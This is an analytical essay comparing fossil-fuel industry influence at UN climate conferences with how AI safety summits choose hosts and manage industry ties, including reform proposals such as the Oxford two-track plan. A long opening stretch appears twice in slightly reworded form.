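# What AI safety summits can learn from industry influence at climate conferences

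## How climate conferences and AI summits are run

The Conference of the Parties (COP) is the yearly meeting of the states that have joined the United Nations climate convention. Governments negotiate how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions, how to cope with the warming already under way, and who pays. Oil-producing states have hosted several COPs, people from the oil industry have chaired some of them, and thousands of fossil fuel representatives have attended. People have long argued about how much that has damaged the talks.

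The AI summits are much newer. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more have followed. They bring together ministers, researchers and the heads of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Summit organisers have far fewer rules to follow than COP organisers, but they face much the same choices: where to meet, who chairs, which companies to admit, what to put on the agenda and who pays.

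### The COP

The COP gets its authority from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty that came into force in 1994. Nearly every state has joined, and so has the EU. Members are called Parties, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program counts 198 of them. The United States will stop being a Party on 27 February 2027, according to the formal notice of withdrawal, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Companies and campaign groups can attend as observers, but only Parties make decisions.

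A permanent secretariat in Bonn organises the climate conferences (COPs). The Presidency, the team that chairs the COP, changes each time and normally comes from the host government. COP31, which ended in Antalya in November 2026, was an exception because Turkey and Australia shared the job. Murat Kurum of Turkey presided over the closing session, and Chris Bowen of Australia led the negotiations.

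Decisions at climate conferences need consensus, though this was not the original design. UN bodies usually try for consensus but can vote if that fails, and the climate secretariat's draft rules of procedure likewise allowed a two-thirds majority vote as a last resort (draft rule 42). *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how, in the run-up to COP1, held in Berlin in 1995, members of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, above all Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, began to insist on consensus for every decision of substance. US-based lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests and car companies advised them openly. During plenary meetings, the lobbyists passed notes or whispered to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates, who would then raise another objection. The chair of the negotiations, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada Oyuela, eventually barred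 anyone without a government badge from the plenary floor.

A dispute over funding decisions also helped block the voting rule that OPEC opposed. Donor countries, especially the US and France, wanted these decisions made by consensus, while developing countries wanted a vote. COP1 ended without agreement, and the COP has used draft rules ever since. The UNFCCC edition of those rules marks rule 42, on voting, as the only one the COP does not apply. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed allowing votes by amending the convention itself, which takes only a three-quarters majority, but they never found enough support.

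This is an early case of an industry helping to shape how the talks work, rather than the content of any one text. The evidence is limited, since Depledge relies partly on what Estrada told her later. She makes a good case that the lobbyists coached the OPEC delegations, but we can't tell from her account whether Saudi Arabia would have accepted a vote without the lobbyists.

Climate conferences also have no agreed definition of consensus. By custom, the President hears no objections, says so, and bangs the gavel, which leaves the President a lot of discretion. In Copenhagen in 2009, objections from six countries blocked the adoption of the main political text. A year later in Cancún, the President, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia, arguing that consensus does not mean unanimity. At COP18 in Doha, the Qatari President pushed through an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty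 on emissions, while Russia was visibly asking to speak.

A Presidency can't impose a text, though. At Antalya it proposed a cover decision, the overarching political text that a Presidency tries to get adopted alongside the technical ones. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the proposal had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, and that the EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU's tactics; they write for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the EU. The COP still adopted many technical decisions. Under draft rule 16, an item that the COP has not finished goes onto the next meeting's agenda automatically, and the adoption of the rules of procedure has been carried over this way since 1995.

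### The AI summit series

No treaty stands behind the AI summits. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, describe the usual order of events: states sign an agreement, the agreement creates an organisation, and the organisation's secretariat calls the meetings. The UNFCCC is one of their examples. The AI series began with the meetings. (The memo's thirty authors include the adviser who led the British government's work on Bletchley, and two people from Google DeepMind, so it is an insiders' account.)

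The host decides almost everything. The British government invited 27 other countries and the EU to Bletchley. The same group took part in the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea ran together, and then France planned for more than 90 countries in Paris. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the series has no governing framework, no central secretariat, no transparent way of choosing hosts, and no system for tracking whether participants keep their promises. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an update published in July, found that hosts still drove the agendas and the secretariat was still ad hoc.

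The head counts in the table come from Alanoca and Okolo's *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (2026), and the Geneva dates come from La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

| Official name | Place and date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | about 100 participants |
| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | same invited governments as Bletchley |
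| AI Action Summit | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | over 1,000 participants |
| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, from 16 February 2026 | 600,000 participants recorded |
| Geneva AI Summit | Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | still to come |

The head counts are not directly comparable because Bletchley was a small, invitation-only meeting, whereas New Delhi combined a summit with a trade expo and admitted the general public. The summits' names also changed as they grew. In *France's AI Action Summit*, CSIS interprets the French choice of "action" as a deliberate move away from an exclusive focus on safety and towards getting people to use AI.

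There is a decent case for running summits this loosely. Before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues argued that freedom to shape the event drew presidents and prime ministers, and that the early summits got results quickly. Within seven months of Bletchley, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about managing serious risks. But one host's decisions don't bind the next, which is a drawback for anyone worried about industry influence. If one government publishes its sponsors' names or keeps companies out of the drafting, the next host doesn't have to do the same.

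The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a separate process. The General Assembly set it up for all 193 UN member states, and it first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

### What "industry-hosted" means

Governments host every COP, and some of those governments own oil companies. The United Arab Emirates hosted COP28 in 2023, and its largest emirate, Abu Dhabi, owns the oil company ADNOC. Azerbaijan, which hosted COP29, owns the oil company SOCAR. Such a host has to broker a deal about fossil fuels while earning money from selling them.

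No AI company has hosted a summit either. Host governments usually have looser ties to the industry at AI summits than at climate conferences. They want investment or have national companies to promote. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) described the New Delhi summit as a monument to India's AI ambitions that was also meant to attract business. A government with these aims has a weaker interest in the industry than one that owns an oil producer, but it still has a reason to run an event that the industry enjoys.

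### Four checks on credibility

A conference is credible if outsiders have reason to believe that it serves its public purpose rather than the interests of its host or an industry. This depends more on evidence than on reputation, and four checks cover most of that evidence.

1. Does the conference keep roles separate? The person brokering the agreement should not also hold a job or a stake that gains from one particular result. Someone with a public duty who does hold such an interest has a conflict of interest, whether or not it changes what they do.
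2. Do the people involved disclose their interests? That means who employs each delegate, who paid for the trip, and which sponsors gave how much. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, but without it outsiders can't go looking for one.
3. Does the outcome depart from what the host's industry wanted? To answer this you need a record of what the industry was asking for beforehand.
4. Does anyone follow up the promises? Somebody other than the company or government that made the promise has to write it down and report later on whether it came true.

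Checking whether an outcome departs from the industry's wishes is the hardest of these, because a weak text can have several causes. Depledge observes that the COP28 agreement did not clearly call for the fossil fuel phase-out needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, and suggests that the consensus rule may be part of the reason. A critic of the host could cite the same text as proof of capture. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing who objected to what in the negotiating rooms.

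Passing one check is also weak evidence that a conference will pass the others. A conference with full disclosure can still produce nothing of value, and a host with an obvious conflict of interest can preside over a text that its own industry disliked.

### Earlier comparisons, and where they break down

Perlo (2025) gives the fullest earlier comparison of the two series in *After Paris*, published a week after the Paris summit. Perlo worked at two organisations concerned with AI risk, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the French Center for AI Safety, and he treats the COPs mainly as a warning. The Paris Agreement took 21 COPs to reach, and its core provisions on cutting emissions are not binding. The Kyoto Protocol did bind industrialised countries, but it exempted China as a developing country. American politicians objected to the competitive disadvantage, and the US never ratified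 it.

Perlo argues that governments can negotiate seriously about AI while experts still disagree about the danger, because governments at COP1 were in a similar position. He dates the very strong scientific consensus on human-caused warming to 2001, six years after COP1 met in Berlin, yet governments there still pressed for binding commitments. He therefore wanted the next AI summit to open serious talks on binding, enforceable agreements, perhaps with draft text ready for when the risks become concrete.

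More than 90 countries, including the US and China, signed the New Delhi declaration, but Hickok and colleagues describe the initiatives announced at the summit as voluntary and non-binding. Perlo's own history gives some reason to doubt that binding talks would have been enough, since Kyoto was binding and failed when one large country stayed out. He also says almost nothing about industry. He attributes the COPs' disappointing results to national rivalry and over-optimistic negotiators, and does not mention the lobbyists of 1995. His comparison is useful on speed and ambition, but much less useful on who took part.

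Perlo concedes that the analogy is imperfect, and other writers have noted further differences. The climate talks had a treaty from the start and followed decades of conferences going back to Stockholm in 1972. They also came to rest on firmer science. The international expert report on AI that Perlo cites recorded that some experts expected society-wide harm within a few years, while others thought it was decades away. This disagreement matters for industry influence, I'd guess mainly because AI companies run many of the tests that might settle it. They can also exploit the doubt, but the fossil fuel industry did that too.

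## How climate conferences and AI summits are run

The Conference of the Parties (COP) is the yearly meeting of the states that have joined the United Nations climate convention. Governments negotiate how far to cut greenhouse gas emissions, how to cope with the warming already under way, and who pays. Oil-producing states have hosted several COPs, people from the oil industry have chaired some of them, and thousands of fossil fuel representatives have attended. People have long argued about how much this has damaged the talks.

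The AI summits are much newer than the COPs. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and three more have followed. They bring together ministers, researchers and the heads of frontier AI companies, meaning those that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their organisers face much the same choices as those of a COP about where to meet, who chairs, which companies get in, what goes on the agenda and who pays, but have far fewer rules to go by.

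### The COP

The COP gets its authority from the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty that came into force in 1994. The states that have joined the treaty, and the EU, are called Parties. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program counts 198 of them, including nearly every state in the world. The United States will stop being a Party on 27 February 2027, according to the formal notice of withdrawal, the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026). Companies and campaign groups can attend as observers, but only Parties take decisions.

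A permanent secretariat in Bonn organises the meetings. The Presidency, the team that chairs the COP, changes each time and normally comes from the host government. Unusually, Turkey and Australia shared the Presidency of COP31, which ended in Antalya in November 2026 (Carbon Brief, *COP31*, 2026). Murat Kurum of Turkey presided over the closing session, and Chris Bowen of Australia led the negotiations.

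Climate conferences make decisions by consensus, although nobody designed them that way. UN bodies usually seek consensus but can vote if they don't reach it, and the climate secretariat's draft rule 42 likewise allowed a two-thirds majority vote as a last resort. *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations* (Depledge, 2024) describes how members of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, above all Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, began to insist on consensus for every decision of substance in the run-up to COP1, held in Berlin in 1995. US-based lobbyists with links to fossil fuel interests and car companies were advising them. During plenary meetings, the lobbyists passed notes to the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates or whispered in their ears, and the delegates would then raise another objection. The chair of those negotiations, the Argentine diplomat Raúl Estrada Oyuela, eventually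 barred anyone without a government badge from the plenary floor.

Both OPEC and a dispute over money helped block the voting rule, rule 42. Donor countries, especially the US and France, wanted financial decisions made by consensus, while developing countries wanted a vote. COP1 ended without agreement, and the COP has used draft rules ever since, applying all of them except rule 42. In 2011 Papua New Guinea and Mexico tried to introduce voting by amending the convention itself, which takes only a three-quarters majority, but they never found enough support.

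This is an early case of an industry helping to shape how the talks work, rather than the content of any one text. However, Depledge relies partly on what Estrada told her later. She makes a good case that the lobbyists coached the OPEC delegations, but she does not show whether Saudi Arabia would have accepted a vote without the lobbyists.

Climate conferences have no settled definition of consensus. By custom, the President hears no objections, says so, and bangs the gavel. This gives the President a lot of discretion. In Copenhagen in 2009, objections from six countries prevented the adoption of the main political text. A year later in Cancún, the President, Patricia Espinosa, overruled Bolivia on the grounds that consensus does not mean unanimity. At COP18 in Doha, the Qatari President pushed through an amendment to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions, while Russia was visibly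 asking to speak.

A Presidency cannot impose a text. At Antalya it proposed a cover decision, the overarching political text that a Presidency tries to get adopted alongside the technical decisions. The EU, the UK and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours. According to Carbon Brief, it had no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), who write for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of the EU, blame the EU's tactics in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. Many technical decisions still passed. Under draft rule 16, any item the COP does not finish automatically goes onto the next meeting's agenda. The adoption of the rules of procedure has been carried over this way since 1995.

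### The AI summit series

No treaty stands behind the AI summits. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, describe the usual order of events: states sign an agreement, the agreement creates an organisation, and the organisation's secretariat calls the meetings. The UNFCCC is one of their examples. The AI series began with the meetings. (The memo's thirty authors include the adviser who led the British government's work on Bletchley, and two people from Google DeepMind, so it is partly an insiders' account.)

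In practice, the host of an AI summit decides almost everything. For Bletchley, the British government invited 27 other countries and the EU. The same group took part in the Seoul summit, which Britain and South Korea ran together, and France then planned for more than 90 countries in Paris. In *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026) write that the series lacks a governing framework, a central secretariat, a transparent way of choosing hosts, and a system for tracking whether participants keep their promises. In a July 2026 update to the memo *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) found that hosts still drove the agendas and the secretariat was still ad hoc.

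*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) gives attendance figures for three of the four AI summits, which show a sharp rise. The Swiss government has set the next summit for June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

| Official name | Place and date | Size |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | about 100 participants |
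| AI Seoul Summit | Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | same group of governments as Bletchley |
| AI Action Summit | Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | over 1,000 participants |
| AI Impact Summit | New Delhi, from 16 February 2026 | 600,000 participants recorded |
| Geneva AI Summit | Geneva, 21–22 June 2027 | still to come |

Attendance figures for the AI summits are not directly comparable, because Bletchley was a small, invitation-only meeting, whereas New Delhi combined a summit with a trade expo and admitted the general public. The summits' names also changed as they grew. In *France's AI Action Summit*, CSIS interprets France's choice of the word "action" as a move away from an exclusive focus on safety and towards the adoption of AI.

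There is a decent case for running the summits this loosely. Velasco and colleagues argued before the Paris AI summit that freedom to shape the event had helped to attract presidents and prime ministers, and that the early summits got results quickly. Within seven months of Bletchley, companies from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia, including China, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary promises about managing serious risks. The drawback for anyone worried about industry influence is that one host's decisions, such as publishing its sponsors' names or keeping companies out of the drafting, don't bind the next host.

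The UN General Assembly set up a separate process, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for all 193 member states. It first met in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. Its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

### What "industry-hosted" means

Governments have always hosted COPs, and some of those governments own oil companies. The United Arab Emirates hosted COP28 in 2023, and its largest emirate, Abu Dhabi, owns the oil company ADNOC. Azerbaijan, which hosted COP29, owns the oil company SOCAR. These hosts have to broker a deal about fossil fuels while earning money from selling them.

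No AI company has hosted a summit either. Host governments usually have looser ties to the industry at AI summits, where they want investment or have national companies to promote. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) described the New Delhi summit as a showcase for Indian technology and a way to win business. That is a weaker interest than owning a fossil fuel producer, but it also encourages the host to run an event that suits the industry.

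### Four checks on credibility

A conference is credible if outsiders have grounds to believe that it serves its public purpose rather than the interests of its host or an industry. Those grounds depend more on evidence than on reputation, and four checks cover most of the relevant evidence.

1. Does the conference keep roles separate? The person brokering the agreement should not also hold a job or a stake that gains from one particular result. Someone with a public duty who does hold such an interest has a conflict of interest, whether or not it changes what they do.
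2. Do the people involved disclose their interests? That means who employs each delegate, who paid for the trip, and which sponsors gave how much. Disclosure doesn't remove a conflict of interest, but without it outsiders will struggle to find one.
3. Does the outcome depart from what the host's industry wanted? Answering this takes a record of what the industry was asking for beforehand.
4. Does anyone follow up the promises? Somebody other than the company or government that made the promise has to write it down and report later on whether it came true.

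Comparing the outcome with the industry's wishes is the hardest of these, because a weak text can have several causes. Depledge observes that the COP28 agreement did not clearly call for the fossil fuel phase-out needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, and suggests that the consensus rule may be part of the reason. A critic of the host could cite the same text as proof of capture. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing who objected to what in the negotiating rooms.

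Passing one check is also weak evidence that a conference will pass the others. For example, a conference with full disclosure can still produce nothing of value. It is also possible for a host with an obvious conflict of interest to preside over a text that its own industry dislikes.

### Earlier comparisons, and where they break down

*After Paris* (Perlo, 2025), published a week after the Paris AI summit, is the fullest earlier comparison of the two series. Perlo, who worked at two organisations concerned with AI risk, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the French Center for AI Safety, treats the COPs mainly as a warning. It took 21 COPs to reach the Paris Agreement, and its core provisions on cutting emissions are not binding. The Kyoto Protocol did bind industrialised countries, but it exempted China as a developing country. American politicians objected to the competitive disadvantage,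 and the US never ratified the protocol.

Perlo argues that governments can negotiate over AI even though experts still disagree about the danger, a common objection to such talks. He says governments at COP1 in Berlin were in a similar position. They pressed for binding commitments in 1995, six years before the date he gives for a very strong scientific consensus on human-caused warming. He therefore wanted the next AI summit to open serious talks on binding, enforceable agreements, perhaps with draft text ready for when the risks become concrete.

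More than 90 countries, including the US and China, signed the New Delhi summit's declaration, but Hickok and colleagues describe the initiatives that came out of it as voluntary and non-binding. Perlo's history gives some reason to doubt that binding talks would have been enough, since Kyoto was binding and still failed when one large country stayed out. He also says almost nothing about industry. He attributes the COPs' disappointing results to national rivalry and over-optimistic negotiators, and doesn't mention the lobbyists of 1995. His comparison is useful for understanding the speed and ambition of the talks, but much less useful for understanding who took part.

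Perlo concedes that the analogy is imperfect. The climate talks had a treaty from the start and followed two decades of conferences, going back to Stockholm in 1972. They also eventually rested on firmer science. According to the international expert report that Perlo cites, some experts expected society-wide harm from AI within a few years, while others thought it decades away. Such uncertainty gives companies a chance to influence the talks, as it did for the fossil fuel industry, but AI companies also run many of the tests that might resolve it.

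AI computing power is concentrated in two countries, while greenhouse gases come from everywhere. The US has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to UN scientific panel figures that Tanner and colleagues report. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent a career on climate, compares billions of emitters with a handful of leading AI companies and a dozen or two states that matter, and suggests that AI might therefore be the more tractable problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), by contrast, says that AI involves more diverse actors than climate does, moves faster, and has more immediate competitive stakes. The essay may be counting only those who build AI, while the other text counts everyone involved with it. The essay also notes that nobody ever claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer,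 and AI's benefits are large enough to make restraint harder to argue for.

Having so few companies to deal with makes it easier for an AI summit organiser to find out what each one wants, but it also makes the organiser more dependent on them. A COP can go ahead if any one oil company stays away, but a summit that hopes to announce safety promises from frontier AI companies needs those companies to attend and sign.

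## Choosing the host country

Hosts have so much influence over both climate conferences and AI safety summits that the choice of host determines much of what follows. Climate conferences have a procedure for choosing the host, but it deals with geography and logistics and includes no check on what a candidate country stands to gain. AI safety summits have no fixed procedure.

### How a COP gets its host

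According to UNFCCC's *How COPs are organized*, the choice goes through four steps:

1. The turn passes to one of the five UN regional groups: Africa, Asia-Pacific, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, or Western Europe and Others. (The "Others" include Australia, Canada and the United States.)
2. The governments in that group consult until they agree on one country, which sends its offer to the secretariat through the group.
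3. The whole COP accepts the offer in a decision, usually a year or two ahead.
4. The secretariat sends a fact-finding mission to the country and reports back.

If no offer comes through, the COP goes to Bonn.

Draft rule 22 requires only that the offices of President and Rapporteur (the officer responsible for the meeting's report) "normally" rotate among the groups. UNFCCC's *Rotation Mechanism for the Office of COP Rapporteur* records that the Presidency had rotated in this way but the post of Rapporteur had not, although the same sentence of the rule covers both. The rule applies to the Presidency, not the venue. COP23 was held in Bonn under Fiji's Presidency because Fiji had no room for the conference at home, and Chile kept the Presidency of COP25 when the meeting moved to Madrid.

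The group largely decides the host, and its decision must be unanimous, so any member can block any candidate. The later steps don't make up for what the group leaves out. The fact-finding mission checks that the "logistical, technical and financial elements" are in place, and the annexes to *How to COP* (2023), the UNFCCC secretariat's handbook for hosts, cover topics such as meeting space, hotels, transport and the conference's carbon footprint. UNFCCC also states that it has no conflict of interest policy for selecting the President.

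The COP adds little scrutiny when it accepts a host. UNFCCC's *Dates and venues of future sessions* (2025), the draft decision from COP30, accepts Turkey for 2026 and Ethiopia for 2027. It sets the dates, instructs the secretariat to negotiate a host country agreement and warns of the risks of choosing a host late. It includes no conditions on a host's energy policy, state companies or sponsors.

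### The UAE and Azerbaijan

The UAE became the host of COP28 through the ordinary procedure. It was the Asia-Pacific group's turn, and the COP accepted the UAE's offer at Glasgow in 2021. A year later, negotiators were working from a draft that only repeated the thanks to the UAE (UNFCCC's *Dates and venues of future sessions* (2022)). The UAE named the head of its national oil company as President in January 2023, fourteen months after Glasgow. Governments that might have objected to an oil executive as President had accepted the host without knowing who the President would be.

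It was Eastern Europe's turn to host COP29, and the group nearly failed to agree on a country. Russia, under EU sanctions over its invasion of Ukraine, refused to accept any EU member as host, which ruled out Bulgaria. Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had fought repeatedly over Nagorno-Karabakh, blocked each other's bids. In December 2023, during COP28, the two countries announced a prisoner exchange, and as part of the same settlement Armenia dropped its bid and backed Azerbaijan's. The COP accepted Azerbaijan a few days later.

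This left Azerbaijan eleven months to prepare. A war and a prisoner exchange had determined which country would broker a global deal on climate finance. No public account of the contest suggests that anyone in the group considered Azerbaijan's dependence on oil and gas exports. A unanimity rule lets a government object for any reason, so Russia's veto didn't have to concern climate policy.

In both cases, the evidence suggests that the selection procedure made nobody responsible for asking about the host's ties to the oil industry. It doesn't show that an oil-producing state was chosen because it lobbied for its industry.

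### Turkey against Australia

A country from the UN's Western European and Others Group was due to host COP31, and both Turkey and Australia wanted to. Australia had spent three years preparing a bid with the Pacific islands to hold the conference in Adelaide and draw attention to rising seas. By one count, reported in The Global Observatory's *Whose COP Is It Anyway?* (2026), 23 of the group's 28 members supported Australia. Turkey offered to bring rich and poor countries closer together, and refused to withdraw.

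Turkey had stepped aside once before, giving up its bid for COP26 in return for Britain's offer of an investment conference and support for Turkish candidates for international posts. This time, according to the unnamed sources in Carbon Pulse's *COP30* (2025), Australia offered an economic package that included help for Turkey's rare earths industry. Turkey was at one point willing to withdraw in return for leaving Annex I, the climate convention's list of industrialised countries. Australia couldn't deliver this because it would have required changing the convention.

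The fallback to Bonn was supposed to push Australia and Turkey towards agreement, and it did, but mostly by putting pressure on Australia, the more accommodating of the two. Germany didn't want to host, and a German state secretary chaired the meeting that settled the matter. Carbon Pulse's sources said that Berlin pressed Australia harder because it expected less success with Turkey. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had already said publicly that he would not veto the Turkish bid. His climate minister, Chris Bowen, argued that going to Bonn would mean a year with no President and no plan. Conceding may also have been easier because the conference could have cost Australia more than $1 billion and its cabinet was reportedly divided.

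These details come largely from anonymous diplomats in the last days of a negotiation, so the motives are less certain than the result. The Global Observatory says that Turkey won by not stepping aside, and warns that future candidates may hold up the decision in the hope of private benefits.

Fossil fuels played little part in the contest, although Il Post's *I paesi che guidano la conferenza sul clima hanno una cosa in* (2026) points out that both candidates, Turkey and Australia, depend on coal. Australia even argued in its pitch that, as a large fossil fuel producer, it could show how such a country changes course.

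The two governments wrote down their settlement in a short public document, UNFCCC's *Türkiye-Australia Partnership Modalities* (2025). It divides the work like this:

| Turkey | Australia |
|---|---|
| COP31 President, elected by the COP | "President of Negotiations", assigned by the COP31 President |
| Venue, logistics and leaders' summit | Consultations during the year and the preparatory meeting in the Pacific |
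| Observance of the draft rules of procedure | Choice of the ministers and others who lead negotiating groups |
| The action agenda (voluntary initiatives outside the negotiations) | Draft texts |

Australia had "exclusive authority" over the negotiations, but the Turkish President had delegated it. If the two disagreed, they were to keep consulting until both were satisfied, and the document names nobody to break a tie.

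For the Pacific states this was second best. In an AFP report carried by TerraDaily, Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, said it was much better than nothing.

### Should hosts have to qualify?

In November 2024, during COP29 in Baku, a group of senior climate figures published an open letter calling for strict eligibility criteria for hosts, to exclude countries that do not support the transition away from fossil energy. The signatories included Ban Ki-moon, the former UN Secretary-General, and Christiana Figueres, who ran the UN climate secretariat when governments adopted the Paris Agreement.

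The anti-corruption group Transparency International has instead asked for rules that would bind any host without restricting which countries can host. *Why COP31 must break free from fossil fuel influence* (Suba, 2026) calls on the Turkish and Australian leadership to publish full lists of its team, disclose its funding and partnerships, and release summaries of its meetings with outside interests. It also asks them to refuse sponsors and consultants with ties to fossil fuels or other heavily polluting industries.

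Supporters of the present system reply that rotation gives every region a turn, and that requiring hosts to meet a climate standard would deny some regions theirs. The seriousness of this problem depends on the standard. Suba counts around 80 countries that back language on phasing out fossil fuels, and 24 that endorsed the Belém Declaration, a COP30 pledge to advance the transition away from them. Limiting hosts to the 80 would exclude about 60% of the convention's 198 Parties, and limiting them to the 24 would exclude nearly 90%. A rule against fossil fuel producers would have excluded Britain and Brazil along with the UAE.

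Poor countries could lose out as well. Some depend on oil or gas revenue and can't easily promise to give it up without financial help, which COPs are partly meant to arrange. The pool of willing hosts is already small. India withdrew its bid for COP33 in April 2026 (Onmanorama, 2026), and a government might hesitate to host given the estimated cost to Australia.

A test based on stated support also admits countries with a large interest in the outcome. Australia, one of the world's biggest coal exporters, endorsed the Belém Declaration. The letter's criterion may therefore exclude too many countries and still be easy for a well-prepared producer to meet.

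In practice, the COP would also have to adopt the criteria by consensus, so any country that expects to fail them could block them. Countries struggle to agree on procedure even when they face no such direct threat. According to Chatterjee and Kung, the Parties at Antalya could not agree on an item about how the UNFCCC makes decisions and carried it over to the next session.

Disclosure looks like the more promising reform, especially if it comes earlier. Suba made his demands in April 2026, about five months after the COP had accepted Turkey, which was too late to use the choice of host as leverage. A regional group could instead ask each candidate, before the host is chosen, whom it intends to appoint as President and what the state owns in the industries under negotiation. The candidate's promises could then go into the host country agreement, which every host has to sign anyway. Governments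 could still have chosen the UAE under this process, but they would have known in 2021 what they learned about COP28 in 2023, assuming the UAE had already decided whom to appoint.

Holding COPs in Bonn more often would avoid some of these problems. Fiji presided over COP23 there, which showed that a small, vulnerable state can lead a COP without having the facilities to host it. But diplomats treat a COP in Bonn as a sign of failure, and Germany would have to agree to host them.

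### How the AI summits get their hosts

Governments volunteer to host AI summits and decide among themselves who will do it. Britain used the Bletchley meeting to arrange the next two summits, in Seoul and Paris. But three weeks before the Paris summit, no one had announced who would host after France. In *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Clifford and colleagues could only infer from India's role as co-chair that it might be next. They asked for a more transparent way of choosing hosts.

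Each host volunteers for its own reasons. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted his country to be the home of global AI safety regulation. South Korea, which was aiming to join the leading AI powers, kept safety on the programme and added innovation and inclusivity.

In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe the Paris summit as a successful fundraiser and a stage for President Macron's "third way" between America and China. France announced $112 billion for AI at the summit, which it also presented as AI's equivalent of a COP. Companies had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks in time for Paris, but the official programme had no session to follow up on that promise. India, which hosted a year later, also had largely commercial aims, and Switzerland will host the next summit.

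The French case shows how easily a host can drop an earlier summit's unfinished work. At a COP, draft rule 16 would have put that work back on the agenda. France may have dropped the follow-up because it was courting investors, but Campos and Touzet don't prove this, and they had reason to judge the summit harshly because they were arguing for more attention to safety. France also thought that fears about AI were exaggerated, which would explain the same programme.

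### The Oxford plan

In a memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Velasco and colleagues proposed replacing this improvisation with a fixed structure of two tracks. Track 1 would address how to govern the most advanced AI, and would consist of a core group of states and the leading AI companies, with the companies possibly attending as observers. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and discuss how AI can serve the public interest. The host would set the agenda for Track 2, while the Track 1 states would set their own.

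Hosting would rotate between regions. Within a region, Track 1 countries would bid, and the Track 1 group would choose between them two years in advance. The previous, current and next hosts would work together as a "troika", as they do in the G20. Campos and Touzet support the two tracks as a way to protect the safety agenda from hosts with other priorities.

The plan has clear advantages over the climate procedure. Members don't vote on COP hosts, although Velasco and colleagues give the COP as their example of a bidding system in which members do. The lack of a vote is why one holdout could beat a candidate with 23 supporters, and a vote would have sent COP31 to Adelaide. Two years' notice would also leave time to examine a candidate, and a shared agenda would make it harder for one host to drop the last summit's promises.

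Deciding which countries can bid to host is difficult. Velasco and colleagues suggest choosing Track 1 members by criteria such as national AI capabilities and jurisdiction over companies that develop state-of-the-art AI. Their provisional list has fifteen countries and the EU, with no member from Africa or Latin America. If only these members could bid, a rotation between regions would have to skip both. Switzerland isn't on the list either. A similar rule at climate conferences would reserve the Presidency for countries with large energy industries.

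The reason for the restriction is that a government with frontier AI companies in its territory understands the technology and can pass laws that bind them, whereas a host without any depends on the companies' goodwill. But the same government also gains when those companies do well. Velasco and colleagues also recommend neutral venues, so that the major AI powers will come, which is hard to reconcile with a pool of hosts made up mostly of those powers' competitors and allies. The memo includes no test of a candidate's commercial interests, so the summit series is left with the same gap as the COP.

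One fix would be to let any attending country bid to host, while the Track 1 states vote on the bids. Small countries would probably need help with the cost.

### Pairing a leading AI state with another country

Dennis and colleagues took on the same dilemma more directly. They thought it might be important for the host to have companies at the AI frontier, saw that this would exclude most countries, and suggested that a leading AI state and another country run each summit together. (Four of the five authors also signed the Oxford memo, so the two proposals aren't independent.)

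Co-hosting with a second country is an attractive way to widen representation. Whether it also protects against industry influence depends on what the second country controls, which the proposal doesn't specify. A partner that decides who is invited or drafts the final text might limit that influence, but one that only provides the venue and hospitality won't.

AI summits have already had versions of shared leadership, with Britain and South Korea in Seoul and France and India in Paris. COP31 is a more demanding test of this because its two leaders had been rivals, they divided the powers in writing, and they had to bring nearly 200 governments to agreement.

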